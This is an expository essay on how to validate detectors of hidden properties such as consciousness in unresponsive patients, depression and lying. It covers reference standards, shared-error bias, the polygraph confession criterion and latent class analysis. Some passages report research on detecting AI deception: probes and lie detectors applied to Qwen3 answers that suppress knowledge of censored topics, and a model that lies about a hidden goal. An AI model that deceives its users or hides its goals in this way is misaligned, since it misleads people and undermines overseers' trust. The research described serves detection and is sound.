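# Validating detectors of hidden properties when no ground truth exists

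## The problem of testing a detector when the truth cannot be checked

A hidden property is one that an observer can detect only through its effects or the subject's own report. The standard example is consciousness in a patient who cannot move or speak. Other examples are whether a false statement is a lie or an honest mistake and, perhaps, whether someone has a mental disorder. Neurologists, psychiatrists and AI researchers all build detectors for such properties. A detector is any procedure that gives a verdict or a score on whether the property is present. Researchers ordinarily test a detector by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, meaning the actual presence or absence of the property in each case. Nobody has the ground truth for a hidden property, so they score the detector against a substitute, called the reference standard, which may itself be wrong.

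### Three cases

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues told a 23-year-old woman in an MRI scanner to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. A severe brain injury five months earlier had left her in a vegetative state, awake at times but with no behaviour that suggested awareness. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that blood flow rose in distinct brain regions for each task, much as it did in healthy volunteers. The detector here is the scan, together with the rule for deciding that a pattern counts as a response. It can be checked against two substitutes for the truth, which give conflicting answers. The bedside examination relies on movement, which *Can she hear me?* (2026) describes as traditionally the only reliable proxy clinicians had for these abilities. Judged by that examination, she was unaware and the scan was misleading. But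 if her resemblance to volunteers whose consciousness nobody disputes is the standard, she was aware and the examination failed to detect it.

Qwen3, a Chinese family of language models, often gives false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It occasionally answers correctly on the same subjects, so in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) treat it as a model that has the knowledge and suppresses it. They tried several lie detectors on its answers. One showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Another was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). To label the answers, they had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question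 20 times and kept the facts that appeared at least three times. Gemini 3 Flash checked those facts and then graded Qwen3's answers against them. The labels therefore depend on other models' judgement of what is true, and the only evidence that Qwen3 knew better is its occasional correct answers.

The third case is a routine screen for depression. A patient at a clinic fills in the PHQ-9, a nine-item form about symptoms over the past two weeks, and a total of 10 or more out of 27 flags possible depression. The usual reference standard is a diagnostic interview such as the SCID, in which a trained clinician works through the official criteria and may add their own questions. Negeri and colleagues pooled data on 44,503 participants from many studies. According to *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, they found that the form flagged 85% of the people whom such interviews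 classed as depressed and cleared 85% of the rest. But the interview is also a detector, and it draws on the same person's account of the same complaints. The form's nine items also correspond to the nine criteria for a depressive episode in the American psychiatric manual, as *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* notes.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

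Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested a much larger group of 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres. Some had fMRI, as Owen's patient did, some had EEG, which records from electrodes on the scalp, and about a third had both. Trained staff also examined every patient at the bedside. The table below uses a visible response to commands as the reference standard.

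| | Responds at the bedside | Does not respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan or EEG positive | 43 | 60 | 103 |
| Scan and EEG negative | 69 | 181 | 250 |
| Total | 112 | 241 | 353 |

Sensitivity is the share the detector flags of the cases that have the property, here 43 of 112, or 38%. Specificity is the share it clears of the cases that lack the property, here 181 of 241, or 75%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the property, here 112 of 353, or 32%.

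All three numbers depend on the column headings. The 60 patients in the top row are false alarms only if the bedside examination is taken as the truth. Bodien and colleagues instead call them cases of cognitive motor dissociation, people who carry out a command in thought although their bodies show no response, and they are the study's main finding. Hardly anyone doubts that the 69 patients who responded at the bedside but not on the scan can follow a command, so the scan missed them, unless their responsiveness had lapsed between the two tests, which does happen in these patients. The scan tasks are also demanding. When the centres tried them on small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% produced a response.

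The probability that a positive result is correct depends on prevalence. Assuming the PHQ-9 figures are correct, screening 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, would flag 85 of the 100 and 135 of the other 900. Only 85 of the 220 people flagged (39%) would be depressed. If 500 of the 1,000 were depressed, 85% of the people flagged would be depressed.

Many detectors give a score, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random case with the property scores above a random case without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a detector that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. *Clinical reappraisal of the composite international diagnostic interview version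 3.3*, a study in Qatar, compared the CIDI, a fully scripted interview that people without clinical training can administer, with the SCID. For depression, the CIDI had a sensitivity of 35.1% and a specificity of 93.8%, so its AUROC is (0.351 + 0.938) / 2, or 0.64.

That is a poor score, and both of these interviews serve as reference standards for questionnaires. Levis, McMillan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of major depression diagnostic classification probability*, compared interviews across 46 studies of women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. At the same level of symptoms, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 3.7 times higher with the MINI, a very brief interview designed to be overinclusive, than with the CIDI. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 11.4, and only three studies used the CIDI), but an earlier analysis of other patients had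 found a difference in the same direction. Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020) summarized this line of work in *Major depression classification based on different diagnostic interviews*, writing that the CIDI and MINI "tended to misclassify" depression compared with the SCID, which assumes that the SCID's classifications are correct.

### The problem of coordination

The natural remedy for a doubtful reference standard is a better one, but it is unclear how anyone would recognise it. To know that a procedure measures X, one has to compare its results with X, and access to X comes through procedures of the same kind. Philosophers of science call this the problem of coordination. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) describes it in consciousness research, where researchers have no independent way to tell which members of a population are conscious, and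 "if we did, we would not need C-tests" (tests for consciousness). Physics has had the same difficulty. According to *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theory cannot settle which measurement standard is more accurate, because nobody can apply the theory to particular objects before choosing a standard.

*The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (Michel, 2019) distinguishes two problems that people tend to confuse. A procedure is inaccurate if its results are far from the quantity's true value, and invalid if it measures a different quantity, however precisely. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the intended property its construct validity. Michel's example is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people in vision experiments rate what they saw in four steps from "no experience at all" to "clear image". Researchers treat the ratings as levels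 of consciousness. Michel suggests that the ratings may instead track the intensity and precision of the perceived content, which the visual system could determine whether or not that content becomes conscious.

A defender of the ratings could reply that they agree with other measures. People who choose the lowest step tend to do no better than chance when they have to tell the stimuli apart, and people who choose higher steps do better. But sharper content would also improve performance, so we would expect this correlation whether the ratings measure consciousness or clarity. An early brain signal, about 200 milliseconds after the stimulus, rises and falls with the ratings, while in one of the experiments Michel discusses, a later signal, at about 300 milliseconds, did not. The early signal is the better candidate for the neural basis of consciousness if the ratings measure consciousness,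 but the later one could still be that basis if they measure clarity.

Disagreement between tests is no easier to interpret. Bodien and colleagues found that fMRI and EEG results in their patients agreed barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They suggest that awareness may come and go in these patients or that the two techniques may measure different things, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

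### Three ways for the truth to be missing

What could break the circle depends on why the truth is out of reach. Sometimes the truth is a plain fact that comes out later or that somebody else already knows. For example, anyone with the records can check Qwen3's account of what happened in Beijing in June 1989. AI researchers can also arrange to know the fact in advance. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

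An experience is different. Most people think there is a fact about whether the woman in the scanner was conscious, but only she has direct access to it. Waiting may not settle the question. If she had recovered a year later, that would have shown that her brain could support consciousness by then, which is some evidence about the day of the scan but does not establish that she was conscious that day. Remembering the tennis would suggest that she had been, but if she remembered nothing, she might have been unconscious or might have forgotten.

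There may also be no determinate fact to check. A psychiatric manual has to draw a line between depression and ordinary misery, but perhaps there is no natural boundary between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses concepts of this kind, such as poverty, whose scope is fuzzy and varies with context, and which lose some of their meaning when measured on any single scale. The beliefs of language models may be another example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes claims about these beliefs as difficult to establish at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst.

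A strategy that works in one of these situations can be useless in another. Asking the subject is the obvious way to learn about an experience, but it is a poor way to detect lying. It is reasonable to set the boundary of a diagnosis by convention, because a clinic can choose whichever PHQ-9 cutoff serves its patients best without getting any fact wrong. Whether Owen's patient was conscious is a question of fact, so a committee that voted on it could be mistaken.

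The same recordings can provide known negatives for one property but not for a related one. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings of patients who had received no command, so every positive result was false. Three of the analyses gave positive results for between 14% and 23% of the patients, and the other seven for between 0% and 6.9%. The recordings provide known negatives for command-following, which are rare and valuable, but none for consciousness, since a patient who has heard no command may be wide awake.

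### Circular validation

A validation is circular if a bad detector could pass it because the labels depend on the detector itself, on something that shares the detector's errors, or on the assumption being tested.

Labels can depend on the detector if the person who assigns them has seen its output. Bodien and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the bedside examiners ignorant of the scan and EEG results. Shared errors are harder to keep out. Someone who plays down their symptoms on the PHQ-9 will probably play them down in the interview too, so the two will agree on the wrong answer. Labels taken from a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, have a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who count a case as deceptive only when the model spells out its plan will label every unspoken deception as benign. A detector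 that merely picks up deceptive talk would then score as well as a detector of deception. Bayne and colleagues describe how the assumption under test can also get in, when researchers use a theory of consciousness to justify a test and then count the test's results as support for the theory.

Every measurement relies on assumptions, because an instrument's readings mean nothing without some idea of how it responds to the quantity being measured. An assumption is harmless as long as something outside the validation that uses it supports it or could contradict it. For example, we can use a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, although this looks circular, if we check it against a gas thermometer that does not presuppose the law being tested.

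To find out whether a particular validation is circular, it helps to imagine a detector of the wrong property and ask whether it would have passed too. Let X be the property a detector is meant to measure and Y a rival. How far a pass favours X over Y is the ratio

P(pass | the detector measures X) / P(pass | the detector measures Y).

If the ratio is 1, passing says nothing about which of the two the detector measures, however high its accuracy.

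A detector could pass the test on the Qwen3 answers by tracking factual accuracy rather than lying. GPT-4.1-mini passed this way when Casademunt and colleagues had it classify the answers as an upper bound for their lie detectors. It had no access to anything Qwen3 might believe, though it had an advantage because it had also supplied the facts behind the labels. The test is valid under their definition of lie detection, which is classifying whether a response is false, but a high score cannot distinguish a detector of lies from a detector of errors. The paired denials of Hollinsworth and colleagues are a better test, because both models give the same words and a fact-checker could only guess which one is lying. But the lying model is also the one that has the goal, so a detector of the goal itself would pass too. They trained their probe mainly on falsehoods that are evident from the surrounding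 text, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that the probe detects the goal.

The EEG analyses show how easily a poor detector can pass a one-sided test. All three of the analyses that gave too many false positives also detected genuine responses. One of them flagged 36 of 38 sessions in which volunteers were counting touches on a fingertip, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on people doing the task. These are reimplementations, and their results depend heavily on details that the publications leave open. A second version of one analysis classified 96% of recordings as positive, compared with 26.5% for the first. For another analysis, Gorenshtein and colleagues traced the excess false positives to a statistical error, and correcting it reduced false positives in new patients from 22.9% to 0.8%. The corrected analysis still distinguished imagined movement from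 rest in 93.4% of sessions with stroke patients. But in another group of 47 stroke patients, it distinguished imagined left-hand from imagined right-hand movement in only 4.3%. It may be detecting only that a patient is busy with a task. That could be enough to show that a patient is responding to a command, but it is weak evidence that they are imagining the movement they were told to imagine.

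## Scoring a detector against an imperfect standard

Researchers rarely have recordings of patients who certainly heard no command. Instead, they usually measure how often a new detector agrees with the best test they have, and hope that the test's mistakes make the result only slightly less accurate.

### When the errors are independent

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases have the property and that the standard has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The standard correctly flags 80 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, for a total of 170 positives and 830 negatives. A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 real cases. Only 80 of these are among the standard's 170 positives, so the detector's sensitivity appears to be 80/170, or 47%. The detector does not flag 810 of the standard's 830 negatives (the other 20 are real cases that the standard missed), so its specificity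 appears to be 810/830, or 97.6%.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formula. Let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the detector's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R those of the standard. Assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true state is fixed, the errors of the two tests are unrelated. Then

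apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] / [p·Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)].

The numerator adds the real cases that both tests flag to the false alarms that they happen to share, and the denominator is everything the standard flags. The apparent sensitivity falls short of the true one by

(1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)(Se + Sp − 1) / [p·Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)].

This loss is never negative for a detector that does better than chance, so independent errors can only make it look worse than it is. The loss is greatest when the property is rare and the standard gives many false alarms. If half of the 1,000 cases had the property, the same perfect detector would appear to have a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82%. The loss also grows with Se + Sp − 1, so better detectors lose more. In the original example, a detector exactly as accurate as the standard would appear to have a sensitivity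 of 43%, only slightly below the perfect detector's 47%.

### When the errors are shared

If the two tests tend to err on the same cases, Subtil and colleagues' formula gains the term [p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₀] / P(standard positive), where c₁ is the covariance of the two verdicts among cases with the property and c₀ is their covariance among cases without it. Positive covariances raise the apparent sensitivity and, in the same way, the apparent specificity. The table gives the results for four detectors in the example. The third copies the standard's verdict on a random half of the cases and makes its own errors at the same rate on the rest.

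| Detector | True sensitivity / specificity | Apparent sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 47% / 97.6% |
| As accurate as the standard, independent errors | 80% / 90% | 43% / 88% |
| As accurate as the standard, copies it half the time | 80% / 90% | 71% / 94% |
| Copies the standard every time | 80% / 90% | 100% / 100% |

The half-copy agrees with the standard on 903 of the 1,000 cases and the perfect detector on only 890, so ranking them by agreement would put the worse detector first. No detector can score higher than a copy of the standard, so this method cannot show that a new detector is more accurate than the standard. Every case where the new detector is right and the standard is wrong counts against the detector. We would also see exactly the same results for the perfect detector if the standard were perfect and the detector had missed 90 of the 170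 cases with the property.

A detector can copy a standard's errors without anyone intending it to. A biomarker trained on psychiatrists' diagnoses can learn their consistent mistakes, and two anaesthesia monitors that process the same brain signal can agree because they make the same error. A detector of the wrong property will pass if the standard also responds to that property.

### Four repairs

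If the standard's error rates are known and its errors are independent of the detector's, we can run the formulas backwards. The true prevalence is

p = (share the standard flags + Sp_R − 1) / (Se_R + Sp_R − 1) = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.10.

That makes 100 real cases. If both tests flag A cases and the detector alone flags B, its corrected sensitivity is

We can estimate a detector's sensitivity from an imperfect reference if we know the reference's sensitivity (Se_R) and specificity (Sp_R), and if the detector and the reference make errors independently given an item's true status. Suppose Se_R is 0.8, Sp_R is 0.9, and the sample contains 100 real cases. The detector flags 100 items, of which the reference marks 80 positive (A) and 20 negative (B). The detector's corrected sensitivity is [Sp_R·A − (1 − Sp_R)·B] / [real cases × (Se_R + Sp_R − 1)] = (0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 20) / (100 × 0.7)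 = 1. The 20 flags that look like false positives against the reference are therefore real cases that the reference missed.

So the correction recovers the perfect detector, but it is fragile. If we wrongly took the standard's specificity to be 85%, we would estimate 31 real cases instead of 100. Copying also distorts the result. If a detector is as accurate as the standard but copies it on one case in ten, the formula gives a sensitivity of 94% when the truth is 80%. With more copying, the estimate exceeds 100%, which at least shows that something is wrong. The correction also requires the standard's error rates, which usually come from a comparison with another standard.

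Composite standards combine two imperfect tests by a fixed rule. Suppose we add a second standard, as accurate as the first and with independent errors. Under the "and" rule, a case is positive only if both tests flag it, which removes most false alarms. The perfect detector's apparent sensitivity rises from 47% to 88%, and its apparent specificity falls to 96%. Under the "or" rule, a case is positive if either test flags it, and the same detector's apparent sensitivity is 36% and its apparent specificity 99.5%. Choosing between the rules therefore requires some prior knowledge of which errors matter most. Neither rule corrects the problem if both standards measure the wrong property.

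An expert panel replaces the tests with several specialists, who read everything known about a case and vote. If three experts were each as accurate as our standard and made independent errors, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. But experts who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes, which voting does little to correct.

The fourth repair is discrepant analysis. Researchers accept every verdict on which the detector and the standard agree and send only the disagreements to a third test, the resolver. This limits the extra testing to cases where one of the two must be wrong, but cases where both are wrong never reach the resolver, and a copy of the standard would still score 100%. Worse, the detector's own verdicts help determine the labels it is scored against. Suppose that the detector is a coin toss and that the resolver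 is as accurate as the standard, with independent errors. Scored against the standard alone, the coin has a sensitivity of 50%. After discrepant analysis, its apparent sensitivity is 79% and its apparent specificity is 56%. Its false alarms count as hits whenever the standard or the resolver makes the same mistake, while many of the real cases it missed are no longer counted as real because the resolver missed them too.

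Subtil and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has called discrepant analysis inappropriate, but they found conditions in which it comes closest to the truth. They considered a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, two references each with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and a prevalence of 10%. With independent errors, their formulas give an estimated sensitivity for the detector of 56% against a single reference, 85% against an "and" composite and 94% after discrepant analysis. Discrepant analysis is closest to the true 90%, but it is the only one of the three that overestimates the detector's sensitivity, which in medicine is usually more dangerous than underestimating it.

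### The polygraph and the confession criterion

The field studies of the polygraph are the clearest example of labels that depend on the detector. The usual police test, the comparison question test (formerly "control question test"), records breathing, blood pressure and the skin's electrical activity while a suspect answers two kinds of question. Relevant questions ask about the crime, and comparison questions ask about vague past misdeeds, such as whether the suspect has ever taken something that belonged to someone else. Examiners read stronger reactions to the relevant questions as deception and stronger reactions to the comparison questions as honesty. According to Ben-Shakhar's *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)*, even the test's proponents agree that no bodily response is specific to lying. An innocent suspect who fears a false accusation may also react most to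 the relevant questions, so the test could be detecting that fear.

To measure accuracy on real suspects, researchers have to find out who was guilty, and about a dozen studies used confessions to do this. *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) explains why this method leaves the test's errors out of the sample. Police tend to use the polygraph when they have run out of other evidence. They interrogate the suspects who fail, some of whom confess. A guilty suspect who passes isn't interrogated and has no reason to confess, so the error goes unnoticed. An innocent suspect who fails has nothing to confess, and because police usually stop testing once somebody has failed, the real culprit may never take the test, so this error goes unnoticed as well.

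Researchers then collect the confirmed cases and give the charts to examiners who know nothing about the cases. The second examiner mostly repeats the first one's verdict, so blind scoring doesn't protect against bias here as it normally does. When examiners blindly rescored 267 charts, the reliability between the two sets of scores was 0.93. The first verdict was correct in every case that entered the sample because the person confessed after failing the test.

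As Ben-Shakhar recounts, Iacono showed in 1991 that such a sample could in principle make a test that works no better than chance look almost perfect. This would happen if a coin flip decided who failed, only people who failed ever confessed, and police stopped testing at the first failure. Every confirmed guilty suspect would then have failed, and every innocent suspect cleared by a later confession would have passed.

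The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a milder version. Of 300 guilty suspects, 200 fail the test and 100 pass. Police obtain confessions from 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass, or 60 and 10 people. A study of only these 70 confessors would report a sensitivity of 86% instead of the true 67%. In general, restricting the study to confessors multiplies the odds that a guilty suspect failed by the ratio of the two confession rates. Here that ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 2:1 to 6:1. With the same ratio, a coin toss would appear to have a sensitivity of 75%.

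The National Research Council's committee examined 194 polygraph studies and found no field experiments. Only seven field studies met its minimum standards. Their median AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for 52 laboratory datasets, where researchers know who is guilty because they assign volunteers to commit a mock crime. The committee accepted that the test beats chance on volunteers who have not learned how to defeat it, but judged that both sets of studies probably overstate the accuracy of real police tests. Laboratory conditions are unusually well controlled, and in the field the examiner has often read the case file, which can influence both the test and the investigation that later supplies the label.

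An informal television test showed how a polygraph examiner's expectations can affect the result. According to Ben-Shakhar, *60 Minutes* asked three examiners in 1986 to investigate a theft that had never happened. It gave each of them the name of a different employee as the likely thief, and each concluded that the employee named to him was lying and the other three were honest. Controlled experiments provide weaker evidence. One found that expectations changed how examiners read ambiguous charts but not clear ones, and another found no effect.

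In a 1991 study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Patrick and Iacono tried to find confessions that did not depend on the test's verdict. They chose cases in which the test had not led to a confession and searched the police files for confessions that came later. Blind scorers correctly classified only 57% of the innocent suspects. Iacono says the study could not estimate accuracy for guilty suspects because police generally stopped investigating once somebody had failed the test.

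Defenders of the polygraph dispute even the 57%. Charles Honts, a polygraph researcher, pointed to a suspect who truthfully denied stealing a diamond ring but later admitted selling it after his brother stole it. Patrick and Iacono counted his failed test as a false alarm. Honts replied that the man did intend to deceive. They disagree about whether the test is meant to detect a false answer to the question or the concealment of involvement in the crime, and a confession can't resolve that disagreement.

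The defenders' most direct reply to the sampling problem comes from US government polygraph specialists. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, reasoned that if confessions select the easy cases, the charts of people who confess should look more deceptive than those of guilty people who do not. They used US Army files on 177 suspects who had confessed and 61 who had not but whose guilt was established by other evidence, such as urine tests or surveillance tapes. An automated method scored the charts, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. If inconclusive results are counted as errors, the paper's test statistics imply correct verdicts for 76% of the confessors and 77% of the others.

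This is evidence that confessors are not always the easy cases, but it does not show that the sample is unbiased. If investigators looked harder for evidence against suspects who had failed the polygraph, guilty people who passed would be missing from both groups, and the groups would still match. Krapohl and colleagues answer that the Army ran the polygraph alongside its other inquiries, which made the evidence "somewhat more independent" of the result. The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, since only 16 innocent suspects met its criteria.

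Earlier studies cited by Krapohl and colleagues have a more basic weakness. In a 1988 study of Secret Service cases, confessors' scores were about 20% more deceptive than those of unconfirmed suspects. Krapohl and colleagues call the gap trivial because the unconfirmed suspects' scores were still far past the threshold for failing. But those suspects counted as guilty because they had failed the test, so the comparison could not have included a guilty person who passed.

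Later work has not settled the dispute. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar concluded that research quality had changed little since 2003 and that the test's error rate was still unknown. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, pooled 138 datasets and found a correlation of 0.69 between guilt and the test's verdict, with inconclusive results included. Accuracy rose with examinees' motivation, which is evidence against the idea that the test works only when little is at stake. The laboratory studies in the pool do not depend on confessions, and they are good evidence that the test has some value. But pooling cannot correct a bias that the field studies share. If many of the high-motivation results come from field studies, selection by confession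 could also explain part of the rise in accuracy.

Realistic experiments are difficult because guilty participants drop out. According to Ben-Shakhar, only one study, from 1982, came close to combining real stakes with certain knowledge of who was guilty. Most of its guilty participants refused the test or confessed just before it, and only two took it. The psychologist David Lykken proposed instead that the FBI give suspects polygraph tests as usual, but lock away the results and interrogate nobody because of them. A panel would later judge guilt from all the other evidence, and researchers would compare its judgements with blind scores of the polygraph charts. Krapohl and colleagues object that the FBI would never agree to ignore one of its tools while it had serious crimes to solve. Even under Lykken's plan, the panel could label only solved cases, but the polygraph results would not have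 affected which cases were solved.

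## Estimating accuracy from the agreement of several tests

The panel in Lykken's plan would also make mistakes, and nobody would know how many. Statisticians can use latent class analysis to estimate error rates without treating any standard as ground truth. They apply several imperfect tests to the same cases, treat each case's true state as an unobserved (latent) class, and look for the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often the tests agree. In its usual form, the method assumes that the tests' errors are conditionally independent given the true state.

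### Three tests and no standard

Three yes-or-no tests can give eight patterns of results. The shares of cases with each pattern add up to 1, so seven of the shares are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two tests would give only three free shares for five unknowns.

| Tests that flag the case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| None | 5,518 |
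| Test 1 only | 652 |
| Test 2 only | 642 |
| Test 3 only | 1,062 |
| Tests 1 and 2 | 188 |
| Tests 1 and 3 | 468 |
| Tests 2 and 3 | 378 |
| All three | 1,092 |

Test 1 flags 24% of the cases, test 2 flags 23% and test 3 flags 30%. If tests 1 and 2 were unrelated, both would flag 0.24 × 0.23, or 5.5%, of the cases. In fact both flag 12.8%. The difference, 0.0728, is their covariance. Under conditional independence, only the hidden state can make the tests agree more often than chance. Let p be the prevalence and let J be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. Then

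cov(i, j) = p(1 − p)·Jᵢ·Jⱼ.

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of the hidden state, and each J measures how strongly a test responds to it. The other two covariances in the example are 0.084 (tests 1 and 3) and 0.078 (tests 2 and 3).

That makes three equations for four unknowns, p and the three Js. The fourth equation comes from the third central moment. For each case, subtract each test's overall positive rate from its result (1 or 0), multiply the three differences together, and average over all the cases. The table gives 0.03276, and in theory the moment equals

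p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)·J₁·J₂·J₃.

Dividing it by the square root of the product of the covariances cancels the Js:

V = 0.03276 / √(0.0728 × 0.084 × 0.078) = 1.5 = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the skewness of a yes-or-no variable, which depends only on how common "yes" is. Solving for p gives

p = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − 1/(4 + V²)) = 0.5 ± 0.3.

So the prevalence is either 20% or 80%, and both fit the table exactly. At 20%, the Js are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.75. At 80%, they are −0.70, −0.65 and −0.75, and all three tests do worse than chance. Swapping the labels "has the property" and "lacks the property" turns one solution into the other, so more data cannot help researchers choose between them. They have to assume that at least one test beats chance. The others must then beat chance too, because the covariances are all positive and the Js therefore share a sign.

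A test's sensitivity is then its positive rate plus (1 − p)J, which for test 1 is 0.24 + 0.56, or 80%. Its specificity is 1 minus its positive rate, plus pJ, which for test 1 is 0.76 + 0.14, or 90%. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived these formulas because they worried that practitioners who saw only a fitting program's output "might simply have faith" in it.

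### Two tests in two populations

Researchers often have only two tests. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two are enough if researchers apply them in two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three free shares, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. This assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The mirror-image solution remains, so researchers again have to assume that a test beats chance.

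Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. The tests disagreed on 13 of 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and on 68 of 1,322 people at a sanatorium in Missouri. From the results, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. An earlier study gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, and found miss rates of 3.0% for the Mantoux and 3.3% for the Tine.

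That is a good result for a method that used no confirmed cases, but because all 362 patients were ill, it checks only how often the tests miss the disease. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume conditional independence for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But a positive result on either of their own tests was a hardened swelling on the arm after 48 hours, caused by the immune system reacting to proteins from the bacterium. Someone infected years earlier who never fell ill could react to both. The 2.7% may therefore be the share of people who had been exposed to the bacterium, not the share who had the disease.

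The assumption that error rates are equal across populations can also fail. Suppose two tests each have a specificity of 90% everywhere, but a sensitivity of 60% in a community where cases are mild and 90% in a hospital where they are severe. The true prevalence is 10% in the community and 50% in the hospital. Even if the tests' errors are independent within each population, the Hui and Walter formulas give a sensitivity of 92%, higher than the true value in either place, and a community prevalence of 3.6%, about a third of the true figure. The mistake can't be detected from the data, because the formulas fit six unknowns to six numbers and so match them exactly.

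### When the tests share errors

In the three-test example, suppose that tests 1 and 2 share some of their errors. They wrongly flag the same 4% of cases without the property (1% if their errors were independent) and miss the same 8% of cases with it (5% if independent). Each test is as accurate as before, but the covariance of tests 1 and 2 rises from 0.0728 to 0.1028, and the formulas attribute the extra agreement to the hidden state.

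| | True value | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 23% |
| J of test 1 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| J of test 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| J of test 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The best test now looks like the worst, because it does not make the mistakes that the other two have in common.

Pepe and Janes checked the method on real data from 666 subjects who had taken three hearing tests and whose true hearing status was on record. They fitted the model without the true status, then compared the results against it.

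| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |

These tests are poor, and the model overestimated their accuracy. When all three were positive, it estimated a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of those subjects were impaired. When all three were negative, it estimated a probability below 1%, but 23% of those subjects were impaired.

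With three tests, the model uses up all seven numbers, so the only sign of shared errors is an impossible answer, such as a sensitivity above 100% or the square root of a negative number. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) uses such answers to reject trios of classifiers as too correlated, but also finds that some correlated classifiers give plausible answers and go undetected, as in the example above.

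A fourth test helps in principle, since it raises the number of free shares to 15 and the number of unknowns only to nine. Researchers can use the six extra shares to add correlated errors to the model, but they have to decide which tests have correlated errors, and among which cases. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which choice is wrong.

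*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) used simulations to measure how far estimates go wrong when a model incorrectly assumes that tests err independently. Each simulated study had 500 people, half of them infected, and five tests. Four were similar blood tests, and the fifth was a bacterial culture with a specificity of 99% and errors unrelated to theirs. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, the model that assumed independence underestimated the culture's specificity, and fewer than 15% of its 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value. This is probably because the model classed infected people whom all four blood tests missed as healthy, and then counted the culture's correct positives as false positives.

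They also reanalysed data on 320 feverish patients in north-east Thailand, whom doctors had tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. One model allowed the blood tests to share errors only among infected patients, and another allowed shared errors among uninfected patients too. The second model fitted the data best and the first fitted nearly as well, but their estimates of the blood tests' specificities differed by 2 to 9 percentage points.

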